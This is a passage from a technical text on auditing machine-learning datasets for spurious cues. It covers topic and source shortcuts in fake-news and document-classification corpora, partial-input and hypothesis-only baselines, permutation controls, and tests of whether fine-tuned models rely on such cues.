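Kumar and colleagues also used a set of exam essays by speakers of eleven languages. Each essay answered one of eight set questions, and each test held out one question. Accuracy fell only from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent. One likely reason is that speakers of different languages wrote on the same assigned topics. Assigning topics is a good safeguard when the dataset's makers can control what people write about.

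Their proposed remedy was to train the network so that a second network could not recover the topic from its internal representation. This raised accuracy on held-out questions in the essays to 60.4 per cent. On the unrelated Reddit forums, accuracy was 22.9 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for the ordinary network. People sometimes mention their home country in those forums too, so a network that ignores country names loses some useful evidence.

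### Misinformation datasets rearranged by topic

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether misinformation detectors learn to use topic when it helps predict whether a training text is fake. They used a program to label the topic of each text in 16 datasets, then rearranged each dataset so that the link between topic and truth was reversed in the test set. For example, if the fake training texts were about politics and the real ones about health, the topics would be swapped in the test set. For comparison, they also trained detectors on a random sample of the same size.

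One of the detectors was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with its weights frozen and a small network trained on top. Its accuracy was lower with the reversed topics than with the random sample in 12 datasets, unchanged in two and higher in two. The largest fall was from 80.7 to 35.1 per cent, in the Tianchi dataset. But in Gossipcop, a collection of celebrity news, accuracy fell only from 88.2 to 85.3 per cent, so the detector must have relied more on other features.

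The results for single datasets are less certain than they look, because many of the test sets appear to be tiny. In Celebrity, one of the two datasets where accuracy rose, the increase from 63.2 to 78.9 per cent would match a change from 12 to 15 correct answers out of 19. Chance is a more likely explanation for that rise than Wan and colleagues' suggestion that a shortcut can sometimes happen to agree with the truth. Relying on topic should lower accuracy in a test set with the pairing reversed.

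The experiment shows what a detector can learn from data in which topic and truth are correlated, but not how common such data are. In Pheme, a dataset of Twitter rumours, Wan and colleagues found that real and fake texts had similar distributions of topics. Topic would therefore have been of little use to a detector trained on Pheme as published.

### Filing numbers on scanned documents

A source cue can be as simple as an identification code stamped on a page. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned pages, contains 400,000 pages in 16 categories such as letters, invoices and résumés. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and the parties who produced them stamped most of them with such a code. *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification*, a paper in ACM's *DocEng '25* (2025), reports that simple classifiers given only features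 of these codes reached roughly 40 per cent accuracy, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing.

A larger audit by Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, raised this to 69.2 per cent with a classifier that used each code's position and format, along with the categories of the training pages with the closest numbers. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category. Larson and Leach suggest that the companies may have filed and numbered similar documents together, though the dataset has no record of this. Almost every code on a handwritten page starts with the digit 5. The original image files are named after the codes, so a classifier that saw only the file names did nearly as well, at 68.8 per cent.

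Trained models depended on the codes much less than these figures might suggest. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, seven image classifiers lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. BERT and RoBERTa, which received the text of each page, lost 1.4 and 1.8 points. The 2025 paper had reported a loss of 11 points for one leading model. Larson and Leach found the same loss for Donut, but it was the exception among the models they tested.

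Larson and Leach also checked whether erasing the codes had made the pages harder to classify. Four image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate without the codes, so the losses in the other models must reflect something those models had learned from the dataset. When they retrained the models on pages without codes, accuracy came within about one point of the original, so for most pages the codes had only duplicated evidence available elsewhere on the page.

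The codes mattered most where the dataset's labels were doubtful. Larson and Leach had reviewed the labels by hand and could not assign a clear category to 3,553 of the 40,000 test pages. On these pages, the image classifiers lost 11.6 to 18.3 points without the codes, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 on the rest. The models had used the codes largely to reproduce labels that the page's content did not support, and an ordinary test counts those answers as correct.

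### The ISOT corpus: removing the obvious cues

Verma applies most of these checks in an audit of one fake-news corpus, ISOT. Haroon notes that ISOT is named after a research laboratory at the University of Victoria. It contains 21,417 articles from Reuters and 23,481 from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Researchers still use it to develop detectors, as in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026).

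Each article has a subject field, and counting its values by class gives a striking table:

| Subject field | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| politicsNews | 11,272 | 0 |
| worldnews | 10,145 | 0 |
| News | 0 | 9,050 |
| politics | 0 | 6,841 |
| left-news | 0 | 4,459 |
| Government News | 0 | 1,570 |
| US_News | 0 | 783 |
| Middle-east | 0 | 778 |

A classifier that saw only this field had an F1 of 1.000, because the real and fake articles have different sets of subject names. The names differ even where the subjects are similar, as "politicsNews" and "politics" presumably cover much the same topics. Any detector that includes the field among its inputs can therefore classify an article without using its text.

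The date is also informative, since 2,926 of the fake articles fall outside the period covered by the real ones. Verma discarded both fields and looked for cues in the text itself. With only the title and body as input, a logistic regression had an F1 of 0.9935. Verma then removed two further problems:

- The agency's name is in nearly every real article and hardly any fake ones, usually in an opening such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters) –". Deleting these openings and every other mention of the name lowered F1 to 0.9886.
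- In an ordinary random split, about a fifth of the test articles are exact copies of training articles. Nearly all the repeated articles were fake. Removing the copies before splitting lowered F1 to 0.9865.

Doing both lowered F1 to 0.9814. Each problem was real, but together they explain little of the high score. Verma removed only exact copies, so lightly edited copies may still inflate the result a little.

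### Why the remaining cue is a style

Verma next ranked single words by the size of their logistic regression weights and deleted the highest-ranked words from the vocabulary, along with any two-word phrases that contained them.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

The classifier's score declines slowly in this table, which suggests that many words each carry a little of the same information. If the classifier had relied on a few revealing words, its score should have collapsed early. Suppose 100 words each point to the right class 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote among them is right about 98 per cent of the time, and still about 92 per cent of the time if an auditor deletes half of them. Real words are not independent, but the same principle explains why a filter for suspicious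 words would not fix ISOT.

The most predictive words suggest what separates the real articles from the fake ones. Those for real articles include "said" and the names of weekdays, because news agencies attribute statements and date events in a standard way ("a spokesman said on Wednesday"). Those for fake articles include "video", "watch", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from web pages with embedded clips and photo credits. These habits of writing and publishing, which together make up an article's style, don't indicate whether a story is true.

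Other results also suggest that the signal is spread widely through the text. F1 stayed between 0.9773 and 0.9835 across nine ways of representing the articles, and was highest with a vocabulary of only 5,000 words and phrases. Titles alone gave 0.9265. Training on 543 articles, or 2 per cent of the training set, gave 0.9334. Verma argues that tasks requiring real inference don't usually become this easy with so few examples. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but legitimate tasks such as sorting sport from finance can also be easy, so the learning curve alone doesn't show that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

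The deletion test also does not by itself distinguish style from topic, because both affect many words at once. The 20 strongest words include "gop", "obama", "hillary" and "republican" as well as the photo credits. Testing on new topics helps to separate the effects of style and topic.

### New topics and later dates

For the topic test, Verma trained on Reuters articles about politics and on fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set contained Reuters world news and fake articles from the three smaller subjects. For the time test, Verma used only articles from the period in which both classes were present, training on the earliest 70 per cent and testing on the latest 20 per cent.

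Verma compared the best of four linear classifiers with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same articles.

| Test set | Fake share | Model | F1 | F1 at matched ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1% | Linear | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 |
| Random | 46.1% | DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | Linear | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9993 |
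| Later dates | 11.3% | DistilBERT | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 1.0000 |
| New topics | 11.9% | Linear | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9872 |
| New topics | 11.9% | DistilBERT | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.9654 |

Testing on later articles made almost no difference. The genuine articles still came from Reuters, and the publishers' habits probably changed little in a corpus that mostly covers two years. Splitting by time cannot reveal a source cue if the sources stay the same, although it is often a sensible way to imitate real use.

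The linear model's F1 fell by 18 points on new topics, but much of that fall comes from the smaller share of fake articles in the test set. The published precision and recall imply that the model caught 95 per cent of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5 per cent of the real ones. If 461 of 1,000 articles were fake, it would catch 438 of them and wrongly flag about 29 real ones, for a precision of 0.94. If 119 were fake, it would catch 113 and wrongly flag 48, for a precision of 0.70. F1 therefore drops from 0.94 to 0.81 even though the error rates are the same.

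To remove this effect, Verma kept all the fake articles in the test set and randomly sampled the real ones so that fake articles again made up 46.1 per cent. The average F1 over 20 samples was 0.9427. The changed class ratio therefore accounted for about 14 of the 18 points, and the model's reduced ability to tell the classes apart accounted for about five. On the random split, the model had wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of real articles and missed 1.2 per cent of fake ones.

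Verma's main measure of lost discrimination is average precision, which ranks the articles from highest score to lowest and averages the precision at each fake one. For the linear model, it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision depends on the ratio of fake to real articles, although Verma says the changed ratio does not affect it. As Verma also notes, a random ranking would score about 0.119 on the new topics and 0.461 on the random split, because those are the shares of fake articles. The drop of 5.2 points therefore mixes lost discrimination with the effect of the ratio. AUC does not depend on the ratio, and it fell by 1.2 points. Some discrimination was still lost, since a randomly chosen real article outranked a randomly chosen fake one 1.3 per cent of the time, up from 0.05 per cent.

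### What DistilBERT learned

On new topics, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.2592. It caught nearly every fake article, but its precision implies that it also classified about 77 per cent of the genuine world news as fake. The result was stable across five training runs, with an average F1 of 0.2575. AUC stayed fairly high, so fake articles still tended to get higher scores than real ones, but the threshold for calling an article fake was too low for the new topics. The best possible threshold would have raised F1 to 0.8023, but finding it would require labelled articles on those topics.

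The validation set came from the same topics as the training set, so it did not reveal the problem. DistilBERT's F1 on it was 0.9995, and a developer who followed the usual procedure would have chosen this model with confidence.

DistilBERT's errors do not fit Verma's explanation well. Verma concludes that DistilBERT had learned the publishers' styles more sharply than the linear model, so its performance fell further when those styles stopped being useful. The topic test may change the publishers of the fake articles, since their subject fields may correspond to different websites. But nearly all of DistilBERT's errors were on genuine articles, which came from Reuters in both training and testing. A model that had learned to recognise Reuters' general style should have classified its world news as genuine.

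DistilBERT more likely learned to treat Reuters coverage of American politics as genuine and most other articles as fake, a rule that would combine topic and style. Reuters' world-news desk may also have its own conventions, and the corpus lacks the information to separate these possibilities. Testing the model on genuine political articles from another publisher would help, because it should accept them if it relied on topic and reject them if it relied on the Reuters style.

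The linear model's results are clearer evidence of a style cue. It was trained without any Reuters world news but still accepted about 94.5 per cent of it. Topic words alone could hardly explain this, but the way Reuters attributes and dates its reports would be much the same in both kinds of news.

The comparison between the two models is also flawed because DistilBERT received the articles with punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the linear model. Verma argues that this favoured DistilBERT and so cannot explain why it did worse on new topics. However, punctuation and digits can be shortcuts too, and shortcuts can help a model on familiar articles while harming it on unfamiliar ones. Running DistilBERT on the same stripped text would show whether they had this effect.

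### Testing on a different corpus

In the last test, Verma trained each model on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and applied it to LIAR, a collection of political statements that PolitiFact had checked. The 1,267 test statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles. LIAR has six grades of truth, so Verma counted the three lowest as fake and the rest, including "half-true", as real.

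All the models did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5398 for logistic regression, 0.5617 for the best linear classifier and 0.5691 for DistilBERT. Labelling every statement real would be right 56 per cent of the time, and none of the models was that accurate. Verma calls this the decisive test and concludes that the models had learned almost nothing about truth that carries over to other texts.

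One would expect this result from models that had learned publishers' style, since a politician's statement has no dateline or photo credit. But a detector with some real skill might also fail here, because eighteen words offer little evidence and the model was trained on much longer articles. The labels also differ, since "fake" describes the website an article came from in ISOT but is a judgement about one specific claim in LIAR. Verma acknowledges that the test changes the length and format of the texts as well as their source.

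Verma checked that every LIAR statement contained at least one word from the ISOT vocabulary. This rules out only the most extreme failure, in which the linear models receive no input. A better check would cut ISOT articles to 18 words and run the same models on them. If the models still separated the classes well, the shortness of the statements could not explain the failure on LIAR. The F1 of 0.9265 for titles alone suggests that short ISOT texts contain many usable cues, but that classifier was trained on titles.

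Haroon's ISOT-trained model failed on WELFake even though both corpora consist of full news articles, so a detector trained on ISOT can fail without a change from articles to short claims. However, both the topics and the publishers differed between the two corpora. Verma proposes collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, for example by using stories that an outlet later retracted or corrected. Both classes would then share the publisher's style, so a detector would need other evidence to tell them apart.

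## Classifiers that see only part of the input, and what a clean audit leaves open

The audits in earlier sections mostly test one cue at a time. An auditor can measure the combined strength of many weak cues with a **partial-input baseline**, a classifier that sees only part of each document, which should not be enough to determine the label. The length-only classifiers above are examples, as is the classifier that sorted ISOT's articles perfectly by their subject field.

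To build a partial-input classifier, the auditor chooses which part of each document to keep, cuts the training and test documents down to that part, trains a classifier on the shortened training set and scores it on the shortened test set. A classifier trained on whole documents may fail on fragments simply because they look unfamiliar, so the auditor has to train a new one.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, show that many weak cues can add up. They trained simple word-based classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. A classifier given only the ten most informative words barely beat always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. A classifier given all the words was right 64 per cent of the time, and a BERT model given the same hypotheses reached 72 per cent. Proebsting and Poliak found a few much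 stronger cues in hypotheses that three older chat models wrote from the instructions for SNLI's human writers. Ten words were enough for more than 60 per cent accuracy on these, and BERT reached 86 to 96 per cent.

### Hypothesis-only models on ten datasets

The hypothesis-only baseline became standard in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used it on SNLI and MNLI, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran it on ten inference datasets. Their classifier was a recurrent network, a type that was common before BERT. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on the test sets (for MNLI, on the development set):

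| Dataset | Labelled pairs (approx.) | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

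The baseline outperformed always predicting the most common label on six datasets and matched it on four. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label.

Few frequent words in FN+ give away the label, so a word list would have made the dataset look nearly clean. A program created its hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise, and some replacements broke the grammar ("That is the way the system creations"). Poliak and colleagues read 200 of these hypotheses. Among those that followed from the premise, 88 per cent of the ones the classifier accepted were grammatical, compared with 68 per cent of the ones it rejected. Among those that did not follow, the figures were 38 and 20 per cent. Grammar was therefore related to both the true label and the classifier's choice, which suggests that the classifier had learned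 to use it.

### Classifiers that see only stop words

Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, applied the same idea to single documents. They deleted everything except stop words, shuffled what was left and fine-tuned BERT on it for six tasks. Each task had two equally common classes, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 57.8 per cent for the emotion of tweets to 77.3 per cent for Yelp reviews, and it was 68.7 per cent for IMDb film reviews. With the full text, BERT scored 98.4 per cent on the tweets, 97.6 per cent on Yelp and 94.2 per cent on IMDb.

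Liusie and colleagues say the shuffled stop words contain no meaningful information about the task, which is too strong. Their stop list includes "not", "no", "very" and "too", which a disappointed customer may have good reason to use more often. The number of stop words also indicates the document's length. Masking the negations and giving every document the same number of stop words would show how much of the score comes from words such as "the" and "of".

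### The control with shuffled labels

Before interpreting such a score, the auditor should check what the same procedure produces when there is nothing to learn. The usual control is to shuffle the labels at random, train the baseline again and score it, and to repeat this many times. If *k* of *B* shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

(1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*).

If none of 1,000 shuffled runs does as well as the real one, the p-value is about 0.001. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) explains that a small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the features and the labels are independent.

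The auditor has to retrain the baseline after every shuffle of the labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) points out that shuffling the test labels alone and rescoring the same classifier tests only whether that classifier beats chance. Retraining tests whether the procedure can learn anything from the data. It can also expose mistakes in the procedure. For example, if an auditor chooses the ten most predictive words using all the documents, including the test set, the baseline will beat 50 per cent even with shuffled labels.

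Related documents should receive the same new label in the shuffle. If a collection contains four reworded copies of one complaint, giving them different labels would destroy a similarity that the real data have. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains classifiers on the internal states of language models, relabels whole groups of related examples together. In one test, it also repeats the choice of settings within each of the 1,000 shuffles.

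The control cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a legitimate one. A classifier that recognised fabricated complaints by their incoherent stories would pass it, and so would one that relied on the word "refund".

### When the baseline succeeds

A successful baseline shows that the chosen part of the input predicts the label in this dataset. Whether that is a fault depends on how it predicts the label. In SPR, for example, a hypothesis might state that a participant in an event was sentient. Poliak and colleagues' classifier correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign", a distinction that is ordinary knowledge about the world.

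Stronger models can infer much more from partial input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent right on a set of school science questions, most of which have four options. Some of the models' written reasoning relied on superficial cues, such as which option was the only object not found in a kitchen. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the question. When they guessed the question, the guess matched the original 83 per cent of the time if they chose the right answer and 9 per cent if they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Even so, a high score on partial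 input no longer implies that the data contain a trivial pattern.

A successful baseline also leaves open whether a model trained on the whole input uses the same cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for hypothesis-only cues. They proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on complete SNLI pairs and another on the hypotheses alone. These scored 91 and 70 per cent.
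2. They selected test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had classified correctly, since these were the most likely to contain a cue.
3. They rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was.
4. They ran the model trained on complete pairs on the edited ones.

One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, she was walking the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis contradicted it. In the new premise, she rode the ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed. A model that ignored the premise would usually keep its old answer and be wrong.

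Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. For five of the six changes, the model was right in 76 to 90 per cent of cases. It was right about 75 per cent of the time on 300 examples from a related dataset. They conclude that a strong baseline is a warning that a model might ignore the rest of the input, but cannot prove that it does.

The model did much worse on the sixth change, in which the new premise turned a neutral hypothesis into one that followed. It was right only 42 per cent of the time, which would fit a model that still treats added details and purposes as signs of a neutral pair. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this result when they describe the accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent. Accuracy averaged 73 per cent over all six changes, well below the 91 per cent on ordinary pairs, so the model probably used both the premise and the cues.

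The answer also varies between datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from a random other pair, which almost always makes the correct label neutral. They counted how often a model's answer changed from entailment or contradiction to neutral. Models trained on MNLI changed their answer in only 47 to 82 per cent of cases, while those trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, did so in at least 97 per cent. Hypothesis-only models had also done much better on MNLI than on RTE, so for these two datasets the baseline correctly indicated where full-input models would ignore the premise more often. But on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, models trained on the full input responded to a swap about 98 per cent of the time, even though a model that saw only part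 of the input scored very highly. A model that only checks for shared words can easily pass this test, because random pairs have few words in common.

Two models can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut in the same dataset. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied 311 logs of an AI agent playing a text game, each with one planted error that a model had to locate. A logistic regression that scored each step using only that step's words found all 311 errors. Planting the errors had also removed the written reasoning from later steps, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 310 times. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these labels, found 58.8 per cent of the errors, and its accuracy fell by about four points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Smaller language models fine-tuned on the labels found at least 99.7 per cent, but their accuracy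 fell by between 31 and 99 points after the same change.

### When the baseline fails

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline scores at chance, because the pattern may be visible only in the full input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this with two datasets they constructed.

For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI pair, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model sees each hypothesis equally often with all three labels, so it can only guess. A model that sees both sentences can read the answer off the premise. A premise-only baseline would catch this immediately, so their second dataset hides the label from both baselines. It adds one of three code words to the premise (A, C or E) and one of three others to the hypothesis (B,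 D or F):

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word gives no information about the label, but any two together determine it. When the examples contain only these nine combinations, both baselines perform at chance.

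Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 per cent, a gain equal to 15 per cent of the pairs the first model got wrong. In one of these pairs, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. Feng and colleagues count the gain as an artifact because they consider the extra word useless to a human reader. That is debatable, because people usually smile at cameras, and some words of a premise are bound to contain real evidence. The constructed datasets support the argument more convincingly.

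A baseline can also fail because the model behind it is too weak. In the DPR dataset, the hypothesis repeats the premise with a pronoun replaced by one of two nouns. If the premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" follows, but "People raise dogs because people are obedient" does not. A person could usually tell which hypothesis follows without seeing the premise, and Poliak and colleagues noted that this design should favour a hypothesis-only model. Their model still scored at chance, as did the best published model for the full task. An auditor should therefore repeat old baselines with current models before taking their failure as evidence that a dataset is clean. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, likewise warns that a score near chance does not guarantee that the data is free of cues.

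### Two words that decide the label together

An even simpler version of Feng and colleagues' code-word example uses only two ordinary words. Suppose "kindly" and "Tuesday" each occur in half of 1,000 complaints, independently of each other, and a complaint is fabricated exactly when it contains one of them but not both.

| Words present | Complaints | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 0 |
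| Only "kindly" | 250 | 250 |
| Only "Tuesday" | 250 | 250 |
| Both | 250 | 0 |

"Kindly" occurs in 500 complaints, of which 250 are fabricated. Its class share is 0.5, its PMI and z-statistic are 0, and its odds ratio is 1. "Tuesday" has the same values, so a word list would show no link between either word and fabrication.

A linear bag-of-words model does no better. It gives a complaint the score *b* + *w*₁ if only "kindly" is present, *b* + *w*₂ if only "Tuesday" is, *b* if neither is, and *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ if both are. To rank the fabricated complaints above the genuine ones, it has to get four comparisons right:

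- "Kindly" alone beats neither word if *w*₁ > 0, and beats both words if *w*₂ < 0.
- "Tuesday" alone beats neither word if *w*₂ > 0, and beats both words if *w*₁ < 0.

Each weight can satisfy only one of its two conditions, so two of the four comparisons fail whatever the weights are, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The best-fitting logistic regression has both weights at zero and gives every complaint a probability of 0.5. A linear rule with a well-chosen cut-off could still classify three of the four groups correctly, so AUC is the safer measure here. Adding a third feature for the presence of both words solves the task, since weights of 1, 1 and −2 give the fabricated complaints a score of 1 and the genuine ones a score of 0. BERT can learn such combinations without the added feature.

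Such an exact balance would rarely arise by accident, and most natural combinations probably leave some trace in the single words. It is more likely in a dataset whose makers deliberately balanced every word. Schwartz and Stanovsky's toy reviews ("very good", "not bad", "very bad", "not good") have this structure. The combination of words determines each review's meaning, so a pattern of this kind need not be spurious either.

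Testing every pair of words is possible, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. Testing them all raises the Bonferroni threshold at the 0.01 level from a z of 4.75 for single words to about 6.25. A pair then has to occur together in about 40 documents to be flagged, even if all of them belong to one class. Two unrelated words that each occur in 1 per cent of 100,000 complaints would appear together in only about ten.

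### Small datasets pass more easily

Single words have the same problem in a small collection. Suppose a word occurs in 20 documents, 15 of which belong to one of two equally common classes. Its class share of 0.75 would make it a strong cue, but

z = (0.75 − 0.5)/√(0.25/20) = 2.2,

far below 4.75. The 95 per cent interval for its class share runs from about 0.53 to 0.89, so the word could be nearly harmless or nearly decisive. With five times as many documents and the same share, z would be 5.0, so the smaller dataset passes only because it is small.

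A small training set makes a partial-input baseline weaker, and a small test set makes its score less certain. This may have affected Poliak and colleagues' results. The four datasets on which their baseline failed are the four smallest, with at most about 10,000 pairs each, while the other six have at least 25,000. The four may really contain fewer cues, since nobody wrote their hypotheses to fit a label, but that is also true of the hypotheses in several datasets on which the baseline succeeded. Training the baseline on 3,400 randomly chosen SNLI pairs would give some idea of how much size matters.

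Accuracy can also hide a weak cue when one class is common. In ADD-1, 85 per cent of the test pairs have the same label. A classifier could give some pairs a slightly higher probability of having the other label, yet still predict the common label every time and equal the majority score. AUC would show whether its scores contained any information about the label.

### Cues that no word list contains

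Some cues are ideas that writers can express in many ways. Suppose 300 of 500 fabricated complaints and 50 of 500 genuine ones mention that the customer waited at home, and each of these mentions uses one of 50 equally common wordings ("stayed in all day", "took the morning off"). Each wording occurs in six fabricated complaints and one genuine one, and has a z of only 1.9. The idea occurs in 350 complaints, of which 86 per cent are fabricated, and has a z of 13.4. A pretrained model that represents similar phrases similarly could learn the idea, but an auditor with a word list would miss it.

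An audit can also miss cues in sentence structure. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, search for these cues automatically. Their program learns probabilistic rules for building the dataset's sentences, without using the labels or any marked-up grammar. It then finds the most likely tree of rules for each text and treats every complete branch as a possible cue. It ranks the branches by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a branch is present reduces uncertainty about the label. For sentence pairs, a single tree produces both sentences, so one branch can represent replacing "man" in the first sentence with "woman" in the second.

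In IMDb reviews, the program grouped expressions such as "30 minutes" and "2 hours", and 77 per cent of the 1,412 training reviews with such a cue were negative. It also found ratings written in the text, including "4/10" and "my grade: D". In 1,235 SNLI training pairs, the subject was replaced with its opposite, as in "man" and "woman" or "dog" and "cat", and 91 per cent of these pairs were contradictions. When Friedman and colleagues ignored the structure of their SNLI cues and checked only whether the words occurred somewhere in each sentence, the cues covered more pairs but predicted the label less well.

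BERT correctly classified 96.9 per cent of the contradictions with a reversed subject, but only 61.5 per cent of the pairs with the same cue but a different label. The second group may be harder, so Friedman and colleagues also edited pairs. For example, for a premise about two black dogs, they changed "a ball" in the hypothesis to "a white ball", which does not create a contradiction. In 71 per cent of 281 such cases, BERT switched to "contradiction" for at least one edited version.

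The method's running time grows so quickly with sentence length that Friedman and colleagues had to leave out about 20 per cent of SNLI's pairs. The method also assumes that one tree can describe both sentences in a pair, which works for simple captions but less well for sentences with very different structures. The researchers split the film reviews into sentences before learning the rules, so they would have missed any cue in the order of a review's arguments.

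### What "no cue found" means

A clean audit supports a conclusion only about the kinds of cue the auditor tested, and only about cues strong enough for the data to reveal. Suppose the parcel company's auditor applies the threshold of 4.75 to 1,000 complaints and flags nothing. Then no word found in 100 or more complaints has a class share of 74 per cent or higher. Words found in fewer than 23 complaints remain untested because they cannot reach the threshold.

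Suppose a logistic regression on word counts has an AUC of 0.52 on 200 test complaints, half of them fabricated. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.60, so the auditor can rule out that this model separates the classes well, but it may still do slightly better than chance. The audit report should give that interval, along with the model, the part of the input it used and the size of the training set, and should not claim that the dataset has no artifacts, which this result doesn't show.

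The result still helps explain another classifier's success. If a fine-tuned BERT model has an AUC of 0.95 on the same complaints, the sum of word cues that the logistic regression learned cannot account for it. BERT must be using something else, which could be the coherence of the customer's story, a combination such as "kindly" without "Tuesday", or an idea that the fabricated complaints express in many different ways.

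## Testing whether the fine-tuned model uses a cue

An auditor has to experiment on a particular fine-tuned model to find out whether it relies on a cue. The easiest experiments compare existing documents, which differ in many ways besides the cue. The hardest experiments change the cue, either in the text or inside the network, and as little else as possible.

### Errors where the cue points to the wrong label

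A model that relies on a cue should make more mistakes on documents where the cue points to the wrong label. Suppose the parcel company's classifier receives 500 new genuine complaints, and 50 of them contain "refund", a cue for fabricated ones. It wrongly flags 20 of those 50 (40 per cent) and 45 of the other 450 (10 per cent). A z-test for two proportions gives z = 6.0, so a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance.

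The errors correlate with the word "refund", but topic could be causing them, since most genuine complaints that mention a refund may concern billing. Scoring billing complaints separately would control for topic, but not for differences the auditor hasn't thought of.

The test also works worst for the strongest cues, because they have few exceptions. In the ISOT fake-news corpus, "Reuters" appears in only about nine of the 23,481 fake articles.

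### Inputs of a single word

Gardner and colleagues tested single words, without context, on an ALBERT model (a relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. They ran each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. For each class, they averaged the probability that the model gave to that class across the two runs, and compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest.

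The high-z words raised the predicted probability by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. These words include ordinary ones such as "for" and "there", so the model had learned more than a few extreme cues like "nobody". The experiment may understate what the model had learned, because half of the inputs put the word in the premise, where SNLI's design balances words across the labels.

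A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the inference dataset RTE showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. Gardner and colleagues think this is because RTE has about a hundredth of SNLI's data. The two models also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison whether dataset size is the cause.

A single-word input shows which label a model predicts from that word alone, but not whether the word would outweigh the rest of a real sentence. Gardner and colleagues warn that models may treat words differently in context.

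### Test sets with the cue balanced or reversed

A test on whole documents shows how much a cue matters when other evidence is present. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on documents where the cue agrees with the label, and *d* its accuracy where they disagree. If they agree in a share *s* of the test documents, overall accuracy is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *d*.

With *a* = 0.98 and *d* = 0.60, the model scores 96 per cent on a test set where the cue is right 95 per cent of the time, 79 per cent where it is right half the time and 62 per cent where it is right 5 per cent of the time. The score falls only because *d* is lower than *a*.

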